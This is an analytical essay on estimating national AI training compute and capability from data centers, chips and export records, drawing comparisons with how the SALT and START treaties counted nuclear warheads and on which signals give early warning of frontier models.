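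Two buildings of very different sizes could do the same job. In a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that one very large model would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 series. OKdiario's *Nvidia sells one chip for every four Huawei ships* puts the Nvidia chips' power draw at about 99 megawatts. The Huawei chips would draw about 355 megawatts at the power per chip implied by Epoch AI's forecast for Horinger. Liang didn't explain how he made the comparison, so the four-to-one ratio is uncertain.

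### From operations to one training run

Outsiders know much less about whose work the chips are doing. Epoch AI labels Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site "speculative" and says ByteDance may own and use the chips at the VNET site. It acknowledges that even with a perfect analysis of a building, it sometimes doesn't know who uses the site or how much of it they use.

A large site may not be used for training at all. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, TechNode (2026) reported, citing Bloomberg. Huawei intended this version for training, according to OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU*, but DeepSeek reportedly plans currently to use the chips only for running its models, not for training them.

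At the speed Epoch AI assumes for this chip, the site would have roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents. An analyst who assumed that a third of them would spend 90 days on one training run would estimate that the run used about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2. If DeepSeek keeps to its plan, the site will not be used for such a run at all.

Chips also stand idle. The demand-side estimate in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumes that training clusters are busy 80 percent of the time but that only 10 to 30 percent of all AI chips in China are working at any moment. It estimates a need for at least 558,000 H100-equivalents and scales this up to 2.8 million by assuming that 20 percent of chips are working. The total would be 5.6 million at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent. The supply-side estimate is also 2.8 million, but the agreement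 is weak evidence because the demand-side total depends so heavily on the assumed percentage.

A training run can also extend beyond one building. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act as one, and warn that clusters of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large run. Satellites don't reliably find clusters that small, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than buildings. They also think inspectors would struggle to tell from power consumption alone what chips are doing if a state was trying to mislead them.

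Little evidence outside the building shows how long a training run lasted. Satellite images can show when a site began operating, and training must have ended by the time the model was released, but the run could have taken any part of the time between those dates. The building provides no evidence about the algorithms, and estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

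### The data-processing inequality

The information inequality given earlier also limits what an analyst can learn from a building, however good the images are. Let B stand for the site and F for the training compute it supplies, while C is still the model's capability. If capability depends on the site only through the compute it supplies, then

I(B; C) ≤ I(F; C)

Even someone who knows everything about a site can't learn more about capability from it than they could from knowing the training compute. By the same reasoning, a site's power can't be more informative than its stock of chips if power matters only through the chips it runs.

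The inequality supports the claim that relevance rises along the pipeline, but it has no bearing on whether observability falls, because it has no term for how easily anyone can find out B or F. It would still hold if every developer published its training compute and hid its buildings. Its two sides can also be equal, so it doesn't establish how much information, if any, is lost between a building and a training run.

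A building can also provide evidence about capability beyond the compute it houses. Epoch AI recognized Amazon's buildings in Mississippi by their design, and a design that reveals the owner may also help an analyst work out which developer uses the site. The developer's identity is evidence about its algorithms and data, which affect capability separately from compute. Knowing that a leading laboratory uses a mid-sized site could be more useful than knowing the exact compute of a training run by an unknown developer.

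### How the errors combine

An example with illustrative numbers gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose a site draws 140 megawatts, of which 100 reach the computing equipment, and each of those 100 powers 1,000 H100-equivalents. Its chips can perform about 2 × 10^20 operations per second. If one run gets a third of that capacity for 90 days, it uses about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The analyst gives each estimate a 90 percent range. A range of 3x means the analyst is 90 percent sure that the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times it.

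| Link | Estimate | 90 percent range | Share of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power | 140 megawatts | 1.3x | 2% |
| Power reaching the computing equipment | 100 megawatts | 1.15x | Under 1% |
| Chip type and speed | 2 × 10^20 operations per second | 2x | 14% |
| Share given to one run, including whose work it is | One third | 3x | 35% |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 2x | 14% |
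| Algorithmic efficiency | Typical for the date | 3x | 35% |

The power ranges are in line with Epoch AI's comparisons, and the chip range is in line with the per-megawatt figures above. The ranges for share, length and algorithms are guesses. The one for share is wide, since a 3x range around one third already reaches the whole site.

Because the links multiply, their errors add up in logarithms. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and the combined range is

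k = exp( √[ (ln k₁)² + (ln k₂)² + … ] )

where k₁, k₂ and so on are the ranges of the individual links. The five links up to training compute give about 4.5x. Adding 3x for algorithms gives about 6.4x for effective compute.

Knowing the site's power exactly would reduce the uncertainty only from 6.4x to 6.3x, while knowing exactly what share of the site the run got would reduce it to 4.5x. Better satellite images would therefore help very little, but a cloud company's records could help a lot. Even an exact figure for training compute would leave the 3x uncertainty from algorithms.

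With a possible error of 4.5x in either direction, the run's training compute could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^26 to 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. If the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve, there is a 23 percent chance that the run exceeded 10^27 FLOP, the level above which two of the proposals compared earlier would ban training. By the earlier rule for weighing mistakes, a government should act on that suspicion only if it considers a missed violation more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

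Converting the range into time requires a rate of progress. If the compute in the largest runs grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold, close to the 13-fold implied by the Institute for Progress figures. At that rate, 6.4x equals about eight months of progress in either direction. A government that judged a rival to be level with its own laboratories could be wrong by eight months either way. The average lag between American and Chinese models has been about seven months, so this method can't reliably detect it. If effective compute grew only fivefold a year, the uncertainty would be 14 months.

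The calculation also quantifies the data-processing inequality. Suppose the analyst would have given effective compute a 90 percent range of 100x before looking at the site. Looking at the site narrows this to 6.4x, a gain of about 1.3 bits of information, where one bit answers a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. Learning the exact training compute would narrow it from 100x to 3x, a gain of about 2.1 bits.

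### When the errors point the same way

The errors may not be independent. If all six estimates were off by as much as their ranges allow, in the same direction, the result would be off by the product of the ranges, about 54x, or nearly 18 months of progress. That is very unlikely by chance, but a single mistake can push several estimates the same way. An analyst who mistakes a leading laboratory's site for an ordinary cloud company's may assume older chips, a smaller share for any one run, and weaker algorithms. If those three errors always moved together and the rest stayed independent, the combined range would be about 20x, or 13 months. A government hiding a large run would also want every estimate to be too low.

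The supply-side half of ChinaTalk's estimate shows how much the treatment of errors matters. Its 90 percent range for China's total compute is 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Those limits almost exactly match the sum of the low ends and the sum of the high ends of its ranges for legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic chips and remote access. Adding the ranges this way assumes that all four errors point in the same direction. Treating the errors as independent would narrow the range to roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

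Buildings are better evidence of what a developer can't have done than of what it did, because the hardware caps the size of a training run. Calculating this cap doesn't require knowing what share of the hardware the run used, and the time available limits how long the run could have lasted. In the example, the only remaining uncertainties are power and chips, with a combined range of about 2.1x. At Horinger, Epoch AI judged from structural completion and blurred fan blades that the first building was running by June 2025, with 19,000 H100-equivalents. It saw no other building in operation until May 2026. At full speed, the site could have performed about 1.1 × 10^27 operations in those eleven months, which would rule out very large runs there, but not a run above the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

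### DeepSeek's 2,048 chips

DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, released in late 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. It reported using almost 2.8 million chip-hours, which implies that the run took about 57 days. In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to around 50,000 chips of the same generation (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek Debates*).

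The two chip counts differ by a factor of 24, but both could be right, because one covers a single training run and the other a whole stock of chips. DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and kept them in more than one place. According to Patel and colleagues, the two companies used the chips for trading, research, training and serving users. Patel and colleagues add that AI companies generally own many more chips than they use for any one run, partly because it is hard to gather them in one place.

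DeepSeek's published cost of about $5.6 million has the same limited scope, because it covers the rental value of the chip-hours and excludes earlier research and experiments. Patel and colleagues estimated that the servers for DeepSeek's whole stock of chips cost about $1.6 billion. Neither chip count comes from an independent audit, since DeepSeek reported its own and Patel and colleagues describe theirs as a belief.

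The stock was also less powerful than 50,000 H100s would be. Patel and colleagues thought it included about 10,000 H100s and about 10,000 H800s, which match the H100's speed but have slower connections. If the rest were H20s, the stock was equivalent to about 24,500 H100s, and the V3 run used 8 percent of that capacity.

An analyst who knew that total and assumed, as in the example, that one run got a third of it would have overestimated the V3 run's hardware fourfold. That error is outside the 3x range and equals about six months of growth at 15-fold a year. If the analyst had also mistaken all 50,000 chips for H100s, the error would have been eightfold, or about nine months of growth.

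In the leaked transcript, Liang reportedly told investors in May 2026 that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, which is closer to 24,500 than to 50,000. But the stock probably grew over the intervening 16 months, and a founder raising money to buy chips has a reason to stress how few he has. According to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a Chinese summary of the transcript, Liang said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and had a twentieth of the computing power. At 15-fold annual growth, a 20-fold disadvantage in computing power would by itself produce a 13-month lag, so his numbers are at least consistent with each other.

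### Users in another country

DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centers, according to Patel and colleagues, but many Chinese developers rent chips in buildings that other companies own abroad. Hindustan Times reports that the Institute for Progress estimates remote access supplies nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives the think tank's underlying figures as about 1 million H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million.

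Other estimates vary, partly because the total is uncertain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk also put remote access at about 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, but its estimate of the total was smaller, so remote access made up more than a third of it. By November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that remote access provided a fifth of all China's compute and a third of what Chinese companies could use to train the most advanced models. Rented chips tend to be newer than Chinese-made ones and sit in larger clusters.

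Leaving out a third of the relevant compute causes an error of 1.5x in a national total, which is small compared with the other errors in the chain of inference, but an estimate for a single building can be entirely wrong. Epoch AI's database includes two large sites in Johor, the Malaysian state where, according to ChinaTalk, ByteDance uses a cluster run with the American company Oracle. Satellite images of a site in Johor don't show whether its chips are training a Chinese model, an American one or none. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what percentage of their compute serves firms based in China, and none would answer.

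Sometimes a model contains evidence of the hardware used to train it. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories were trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Under export controls, those laboratories can use such chips only by renting or smuggling them. The finding indicates what kind of chip they used but not which building it was in.

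A US rule issued on November 16 could produce better records. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Officials will treat operators that don't answer questions about their customers as possible violators. A cluster of 760 H100s draws less than a megawatt, so officials could use license files to identify users at sites far too small to recognize from above. The rule does not currently cover data centers inside the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

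## How did SALT and START count warheads they could not see?

American and Soviet negotiators had much the same problem with missiles as an analyst looking at a data center from outside. Satellite images showed silos and submarine launch tubes, but not the warheads inside each missile's nose cone. Over four decades, the two governments handled this with counting rules, which assign an agreed number to each object the other side can observe.

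The hidden total is

W = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …

where n₁ is the number of missiles of the first type, w₁ is the number of warheads on each of them, and so on for the other types. Satellites could establish n fairly well. The four main agreements differ mostly in what they did about w.

### SALT I counted launchers

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in May 1972. Its text, reproduced in *1972 SALT I* (1972), barred both sides from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after July 1. According to a history published by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States could increase its submarine launchers from 656 to 710 and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, provided that each side scrapped older launchers in exchange. The agreement did not limit bombers.

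The two sides relied on national technical means to check all this. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without access to the other side's territory. Launchers suited that purpose because a silo is large and fixed in place, while a missile can be put into storage. The Congressional Research Service (1982) later warned that if a treaty cut missiles but left their launchers standing, a cheat could secretly put extra missiles into the empty silos. According to the Aerospace Corporation's history, the United States wanted to ban mobile launchers because they were hard to verify. It failed to get a ban and declared that it would consider their deployment inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

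Launcher counts were a good guide to warhead counts while each missile carried one warhead. But both countries were moving to multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. The 656 American tubes were spread over 41 submarines, with 16 on each, so a submarine with single-warhead missiles carried 16 warheads. The United States had tested Poseidon missiles with as many as 14 warheads each. A submarine armed with them could in principle carry 224 warheads, but satellite images would still show 16 tubes.

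The American government knew that launcher counts did not fully measure nuclear strength. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which prepared officials for criticism of the agreement, anticipated the complaint that the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in launchers. By the late 1970s, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), American debate often assumed that the Soviet Union would soon be able, in theory, to destroy about 90 percent of US land-based missiles with only 210 of its 1,400. At ten warheads each, 210 missiles carry 2,100 warheads, or two for each of roughly 1,050 American silos. Counted by launchers, such an attack would have used 15 percent of the Soviet land-based force.

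### SALT II counted by type

The next round of talks, from November 1972 to June 1979, produced SALT II. The treaty still limited launchers, but it set separate ceilings on those for multiple-warhead (MIRVed) missiles. Each side could have 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers in total, falling to 2,250. At most 1,320 of these could be launchers for MIRVed missiles or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Of those 1,320, at most 1,200 could be missile launchers, and at most 820 of the missile launchers could be on land.

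To apply those ceilings, each government had to know which launchers held MIRVed missiles, but satellites could not see inside a closed silo. The negotiators therefore agreed to count missiles and launchers by type. Once a country had flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the country had also tested it with only one. Likewise, if one launcher held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of its type counted toward the ceilings.

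The rule relied on observing missiles at the test range rather than in the silo. A missile under test flies thousands of kilometers and transmits telemetry, radio signals that its engineers use to monitor its performance. The Federation of American Scientists notes in its history of the talks that some characteristics of a weapon become apparent only during testing, which is why each side agreed not to encrypt telemetry where that would impede verification.

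The type rule depended on launchers of different types looking different, but those at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, looked alike. Fred Iklé's *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, sent to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in 1976, reported 180 launchers there, all of the kind American analysts associated with the SS-19, a MIRVed missile. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others older SS-11s, but there was no hard evidence of how many held each. Soviet negotiators said that more than half held missiles without MIRVs and asked for special treatment.

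The final treaty counted all 180 as MIRVed. If the Soviet statement was accurate and the mix had not changed by 1979, the Soviet Union agreed to count at least 91 launchers without MIRVed missiles toward its limit of 820, about 11 percent of the total. To prevent a repeat, the treaty also required any launcher built or converted for MIRVed missiles after it took effect to have externally observable design features that distinguished it from launchers for other missiles.

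Bombers needed a similar rule, because one airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a patrol aircraft. An aircraft of a heavy bomber type was left out of the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features indicating that it could not do a heavy bomber's job. The Soviet Union had six months from the treaty's entry into force to give 31 Myasishchev tankers such features. Existing bombers that carried cruise missiles needed only an externally visible difference from those that did not, even if it had no effect on what the aircraft could do. The negotiators never settled whether the Soviet Backfire bomber was a heavy bomber, and left it out of the count.

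SALT II set no limit on total warheads, but it capped each type of missile at the largest number of warheads its owner had already tested on it. The treaty lists these maximums for seven MIRVed types, from four on the Soviet RS-16 to 14 on Poseidon. The American Minuteman III had been tested with seven warheads but never deployed with more than three, so a count based only on tests would have been more than double the number it actually carried. The United States promised separately to stay at three.

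Several clauses kept countries from evading the maximums. A missile releases its warheads one at a time, making a small maneuver before each release. The treaty counted these maneuvers even when nothing was released, so a country could not rehearse releasing twelve warheads while carrying ten. It also forbade existing MIRVed land-based missiles from carrying reentry vehicles lighter than the lightest already tested on them, since more of the lighter ones would fit on the same rocket.

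The US Senate never voted on SALT II. President Carter asked it to delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would respect the treaty anyway. President Reagan, who had accused the Soviet Union of violations, ended the American commitment in May 1986.

### START I attributed warheads to each missile

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the two countries signed in 1991, was the first in this series to limit warheads directly, allowing each side 6,000 "accountable" warheads. The treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, and every missile of that type counted toward the limit as carrying that number, whatever it really carried.

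For existing types the negotiators agreed on the numbers and listed them. Minuteman III counted as three and Poseidon as ten, both below the maximums that each had flown with. The treaty text published by Equipo Nizkor shows how a new type got its number, which was the most reentry vehicles its owner had flight-tested on it. Some missiles also had a minimum:

minimum = 0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, rounded down

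Throw-weight is the payload that a missile can send toward its targets. Suppose a country built a missile with a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms, used an existing front-section design, and tested it with three 190-kilogram reentry vehicles. The formula gives 8.4, so the missile would count as carrying eight warheads. This prevented a country from testing a large missile with a light load and using the spare capacity for uncounted warheads later.

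START counted many bombers as carrying fewer warheads than they could. Each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the treaty allowed it to carry 20. A heavy bomber without such missiles counted as one, however many bombs it could hold. Both governments feared a surprise attack on their missile silos, and bombers are poorly suited to one because they take hours to arrive and have to get past air defenses. Undercounting their weapons encouraged both sides to rely on bombers more.

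START I could count a missile as carrying fewer warheads than the most it had been tested with because it gave each side more to observe than SALT II had. Each side had to broadcast the telemetry from its test flights, unencrypted with narrow exceptions, and then hand over the recordings and the information needed to interpret them. Each could also make ten reentry-vehicle inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile at short notice and looked at its front end, with covers hiding the design, to confirm that it held no more reentry vehicles than the treaty attributed to it.

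Ten looks sound few for a force of many hundreds of missiles. If a share v of the missiles carries too many warheads and inspectors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − v)^n

Ten inspections have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile if a tenth of the missiles are overloaded, and a 40 percent chance if a twentieth are. Over five years, or 50 inspections, the 40 percent chance rises to 92 percent. Small-scale cheating could go undetected for some time, but inspectors were likely to discover cheating large enough to change the military balance.

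### New START counted what each missile carried

New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, dropped attribution for missiles and counted the actual number of warheads on each one. A Congressional Research Service report gives its limits as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*, a State Department fact sheet, explains that START I counted each launcher as containing a missile, while New START counted the missiles actually in place.

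According to the Arms Control Association, the United States wanted the change because its navy loads different numbers of warheads on its Trident D-5 missiles, so a single figure for the type would have overstated the total. Each side instead declared how many warheads its missiles carried, and inspectors checked the declarations. Up to 18 inspections were allowed each year, and up to ten of them could take place at bases with deployed weapons. There, inspectors were told how many warheads each missile was supposed to carry and picked one missile to check.

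Counting the weapons actually loaded would not work for bombers, since neither country keeps nuclear weapons on them day to day. The negotiators counted each bomber as one warhead, a figure the Arms Control Association calls "somewhat arbitrary". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that this is too high if only mounted weapons matter and too low if weapons stored at bomber bases matter. It adds that satellites could track the bombers but not the weapons at their bases, although American officials had learned a good deal about what Russian bombers could carry from 15 years of START I.

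New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement* argued that a country already near 1,700 warheads, the lower end of the previous treaty's range, would have to remove only 150. It also criticized the bomber rule as a loophole that meant the real number might not fall at all.

### One force under four rules

To see the differences, suppose a country has 400 Minuteman III missiles with one warhead each, 240 Trident D-5 missiles with four each, and 40 bombers that can each carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles. These numbers are illustrative, though the missile figures are close to those of the recent American force.

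| Count | Silo missiles | Submarine missiles | Bombers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads mounted on an ordinary day | 400 | 960 | 0 | 1,360 |
| Warheads with every bomber full | 400 | 960 | 800 | 2,160 |
| SALT I: launchers | 400 | 240 | Not counted | 640 |
| SALT II: MIRVed launchers and cruise-missile bombers | 400 | 240 | 40 | 680 |
| START I: accountable warheads | 1,200 | 1,920 | 400 | 3,520 |
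| New START: accountable warheads | 400 | 960 | 40 | 1,400 |

Under SALT II, all 400 silo missiles count as MIRVed although each carries a single warhead, because the United States once tested the type with several. START I attributes three warheads to each Minuteman III and eight to each Trident, which gives a total 2.6 times the number actually mounted. This example ignores a provision that let a side lower some of the attributed numbers by formal notice. New START's total is within 3 percent of the number mounted but 35 percent below the number with bombers fully loaded.

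The START I figure is a good estimate of how many warheads this force could carry, though a poor one of how many it does carry. The force would have 3,920 warheads with each missile at its attributed number and every bomber full. New START's count of missile warheads was far more accurate on the day it was taken, but it depended on declarations and inspectors.

### After New START

The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 prevented their return, so both countries relied largely on their own intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). The treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. In October, VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported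 that Russia had offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, and that Moscow said it had received no reply.

On November 19 the American, Chinese and Russian presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump wants China in any new treaty. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each, a gap that gives Beijing little reason to accept a limit.

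The United States and Russia are therefore back to something like their position in 1972, although with better satellites and decades of knowledge about each other's forces. The country in the example could increase the warheads on its missiles from 1,360 to 3,120 while keeping the same 640 silos and tubes. The other side might notice the extensive work this would require from maintenance crews.

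### Would a similar rule work for AI?

An equivalent rule for AI would attribute a level of capability to each cluster of a given size, or to each training run that uses more than a given amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act already comes close, since it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The developer can contest the presumption, much as a START I party could lower the number attributed to some of its missiles. Three conditions made the nuclear rules work, and AI meets them only in part.

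First, each missile had a physical limit on how many warheads it could carry, because a rocket can lift only so much and a warhead can shrink only so far. A rule based on that maximum might overcount but would rarely undercount, and overcounting is the safer mistake for a government worried about a hidden advantage.

Chips similarly limit how many operations a site can perform. However the owner uses them, the total can't exceed their rated speed multiplied by the time available. Counting a site at that maximum would be as sound as counting ten warheads on a missile that can lift ten. Warheads on separate missiles don't need to work together, whereas several sites can work on one training run. A national total would account for this difference.

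Capability has no such ceiling, because developers get more from each operation every year, as if warheads kept getting lighter. SALT II banned lighter warheads on existing missiles, and the MIRI draft restricts research on better algorithms for a similar reason. But a new reentry vehicle needed flight tests before anyone could rely on it, while about half of the AI innovations that Barnett studied could have been developed on clusters of eight chips. Without a working ban on research, the attributed number can overstate or understate capability. For example, the European threshold covers GPT-4 but not the more capable Kimi K2.5.

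Overcounting would also be a bigger problem for AI than it was for missiles. DeepSeek's V3 run used about 8 percent of the company's estimated capacity, so a rule that assigned all of that capacity to one run would have overstated it about twelvefold, compared with 2.6-fold for START I in the example above. Unlike the superpowers, which earned nothing from the extra warheads they might have mounted, a cloud company would be using the rest of its chips to serve customers. It would press for a count of actual use, which requires the kind of access that New START provided.

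The second condition was that missiles had to be flight-tested. No military would rely on a missile that had never flown, and the other side's sensors could detect a long-range flight. AI developers also test their models, but they do it on chips inside a building, where outsiders cannot observe them. The nearest equivalent to a flight test is a public release, after which anyone can try the model. But a release reveals nothing about the models a laboratory keeps private, and a government that wanted to hide a capability would not release the model that has it.

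A type rule suits AI better than it suited missiles in one respect, because every exact copy of a model's weights is the same, while two missiles of the same type could carry different loads. If outsiders tested a model once, they would know roughly what each copy could do, apart from the effects of further training, added tools and how long it reasons before answering. Locating the copies is harder. A data center's use is as hard to identify from outside as the contents of the 180 silos at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk were, since the same building can train a new model, run an old one or do ordinary cloud work. Negotiators could repeat the 1979 solution and count every site above a certain size as a training site. That rule would be simple to check, but it would count many sites that train nothing.

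The third condition, slow change, held for missiles because each type stayed in service for decades. Minuteman III was on the SALT II list and is still the American land-based missile. The treaty allowed each side to test and deploy only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and counted a missile as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight changed by more than 5 percent. The warhead number that negotiators attributed to a type was therefore still meaningful when the treaty ended.

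The SALT II talks took six years and seven months. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a given amount of compute at the end of such talks would yield the capability that required about 1,400 times as much at the start. Regularly revising the attributed number would help, and SALT II had a standing commission in which the parties could consider changes in the strategic situation. But a similar commission for AI would need to know how fast algorithms were improving. After two years, the attributed number should rise ninefold if they improve threefold a year and 36-fold if they improve sixfold, and experts' estimates of the rate differ by more than that.

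A counting rule can be useful without being accurate. START I counted a bomber with 20 cruise missiles as ten warheads, and New START counted it as one. Both governments accepted this because they knew roughly the most that a bomber could carry and feared bombers less than missiles. A rule for AI could use an equally rough number if both sides were confident of the upper limit. They can be confident of the upper limit for operations, but the one for capability keeps changing, and they would have to stop that first.

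### How the rules changed what countries built

Governments built and scrapped weapons with the counting rules in mind. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, so the United States and the Soviet Union could add missile warheads only by putting more on each missile. Both countries had other reasons to do this, and the American MIRV program was under way before the agreement, so it is hard to say how much the freeze contributed.

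According to the Federation of American Scientists, SALT II banned the Soviet SS-16 intercontinental missile because it appeared to share components with the shorter-range SS-20 and would have been very difficult to tell apart from it in the field. The Soviet Union could still keep other missiles of similar range. The treaty also allowed each country one new type of land-based missile, with up to ten warheads, and both built a ten-warhead missile, the American Peacekeeper and the Soviet SS-24.

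The two governments also disputed what counted as a new type. The Soviet Union had used its one allowance on the SS-24 and described the SS-25 as a permitted update of the older SS-13. The Reagan administration called the SS-25 a forbidden second new type and included it among the violations it cited before abandoning the treaty. The 5 percent margin for changes did not settle the dispute because the governments disagreed about the SS-13's throw-weight, the baseline for measuring the change.

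Under New START, the United States disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines and converted some B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons. It also removed the missiles from 50 silos but kept the silos in working order, because an empty silo counted toward the treaty's overall limit of 800 launchers and bombers but not toward its limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each change lowered a total that the treaty limited, but the empty silos could be reloaded.

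Something similar has already happened with AI hardware under export controls. Nvidia sold China the H800 to comply with an American rule, then designed the H20 after officials tightened the rule. The H20's low rated speed may understate how well it runs models that answer users' queries. A treaty that used rated speed to convert chips into H100-equivalents would count seven H20s as roughly one H100, which would give both sides a reason to build more chips like the H20.

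## Which signals come early enough to act on?

A government that learns about a dangerous AI model on the day of its release has almost no time to respond. One that sees a large data center under construction may have two years, but can't tell which models, if any, will be trained there. Negotiators choosing what to monitor therefore have to consider how early a signal appears, as well as how easy it is to observe and how much it reveals about capability.

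### How much notice does each stage give?

TSMC's first Arizona factory took about three and a half years to go from the start of construction in April 2021 to volume production in late 2024. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI also assumes three months between the sale of a chip and its use. DeepSeek's training run for V3 took about 57 days. According to ChinaTalk, American developers often keep their strongest models in-house for months after training, which probably hides about two months of their lead over Chinese laboratories.

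Counting backwards from a model's release, these durations give the rough notice that each event provides when a developer starts from nothing.

| Event | Notice before release |
|---|---|
| Work begins on a chip factory | About 4 years |
| Work begins on a large data center | Up to 28 months |
| The developer buys the chips | About 7 months |
| Training begins | About 4 months |
| Internal use begins | About 2 months |
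| Release | None |

The calculations leave out chip orders, which come before sales but which buyers rarely announce. They also leave out post-training, testing and any waiting between stages, so the actual warning time could be longer.

The notice from construction could also be much shorter. In October 2024 Nvidia announced that it and xAI, now SpaceXAI, had built Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 chips in Memphis, in 122 days. Training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. xAI had moved into an existing factory building, so an analyst looking for cleared land and new foundations would have found little. At that pace, the notice falls from 28 months to about eight.

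The first three rows don't apply to a developer that already owns enough chips. Its buildings went up long ago, perhaps for another purpose, so the first new event is the start of a training run, which leaves no visible structure. Observers can infer from a building what its developer will be able to do for as long as it stands, but not when the developer will use that ability.

### The months between internal use and release

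Outsiders usually learn what a model can do some time after its developer does. METR, a research organization that measures how long a task AI models can complete, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added the result to its public chart on May 8. Anyone who relied on the chart was between five and ten weeks behind METR, and further behind Anthropic, which had the model first.

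The delay affects the two countries differently. ChinaTalk cites evidence that Chinese laboratories tend to rush their models out, so an official in Beijing who watches American releases has more outdated information than an official in Washington who watches Chinese ones. If effective compute at the frontier grows 13-fold a year, the rate implied by the Institute for Progress figures, it grows about 1.5-fold in two months.

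Safety rules could lengthen the delay. ChinaTalk considers what would happen if American laboratories held each new model for an extra six months to test it. The internal model would then be eight months ahead of the public one, a lead equivalent to about 5.5 times as much effective compute. Rivals who could see only public models would know less about what the laboratories had built. A government that wants both long testing and mutual warning would have to share some test results.

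Officials can review models earlier if developers let them. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking some AI companies to let the government review powerful new models 30 days before release, according to the editors' introduction to *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026). Thirty days may be enough to examine a model before the public gets it. But if the developer uses the model internally for two months before release, the review starts halfway through that period. That is late for an agreement on automated AI research, where the risk comes from internal use.

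### What an ambiguous early signal is worth

Early signals have many possible explanations. A company that buys 100,000 chips may be planning a forbidden training run, but it may also want to serve more customers or rent the chips out. A demonstrated capability is much less ambiguous, since there are few innocent explanations for a model that can design a pathogen, but it can be observed only after the model exists.

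The value of an ambiguous signal depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 sites and 2 percent of them violate it. One monitoring method, perhaps a check for unusual chip purchases, flags 90 percent of violators and 10 percent of compliant sites. Another, perhaps staff reports, flags 60 percent of violators and 2 percent of compliant sites.

| | Violators | Innocent sites | Chance that a site is a violator |
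|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Flagged by the first method | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| Flagged by both methods | About 11 | About 2 | 85% |

The first method catches nearly every violator, yet five of every six sites it flags are innocent, because there are so many more innocent sites to begin with. The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds after both = (2 ÷ 98) × (90 ÷ 10) × (60 ÷ 2) ≈ 5.5

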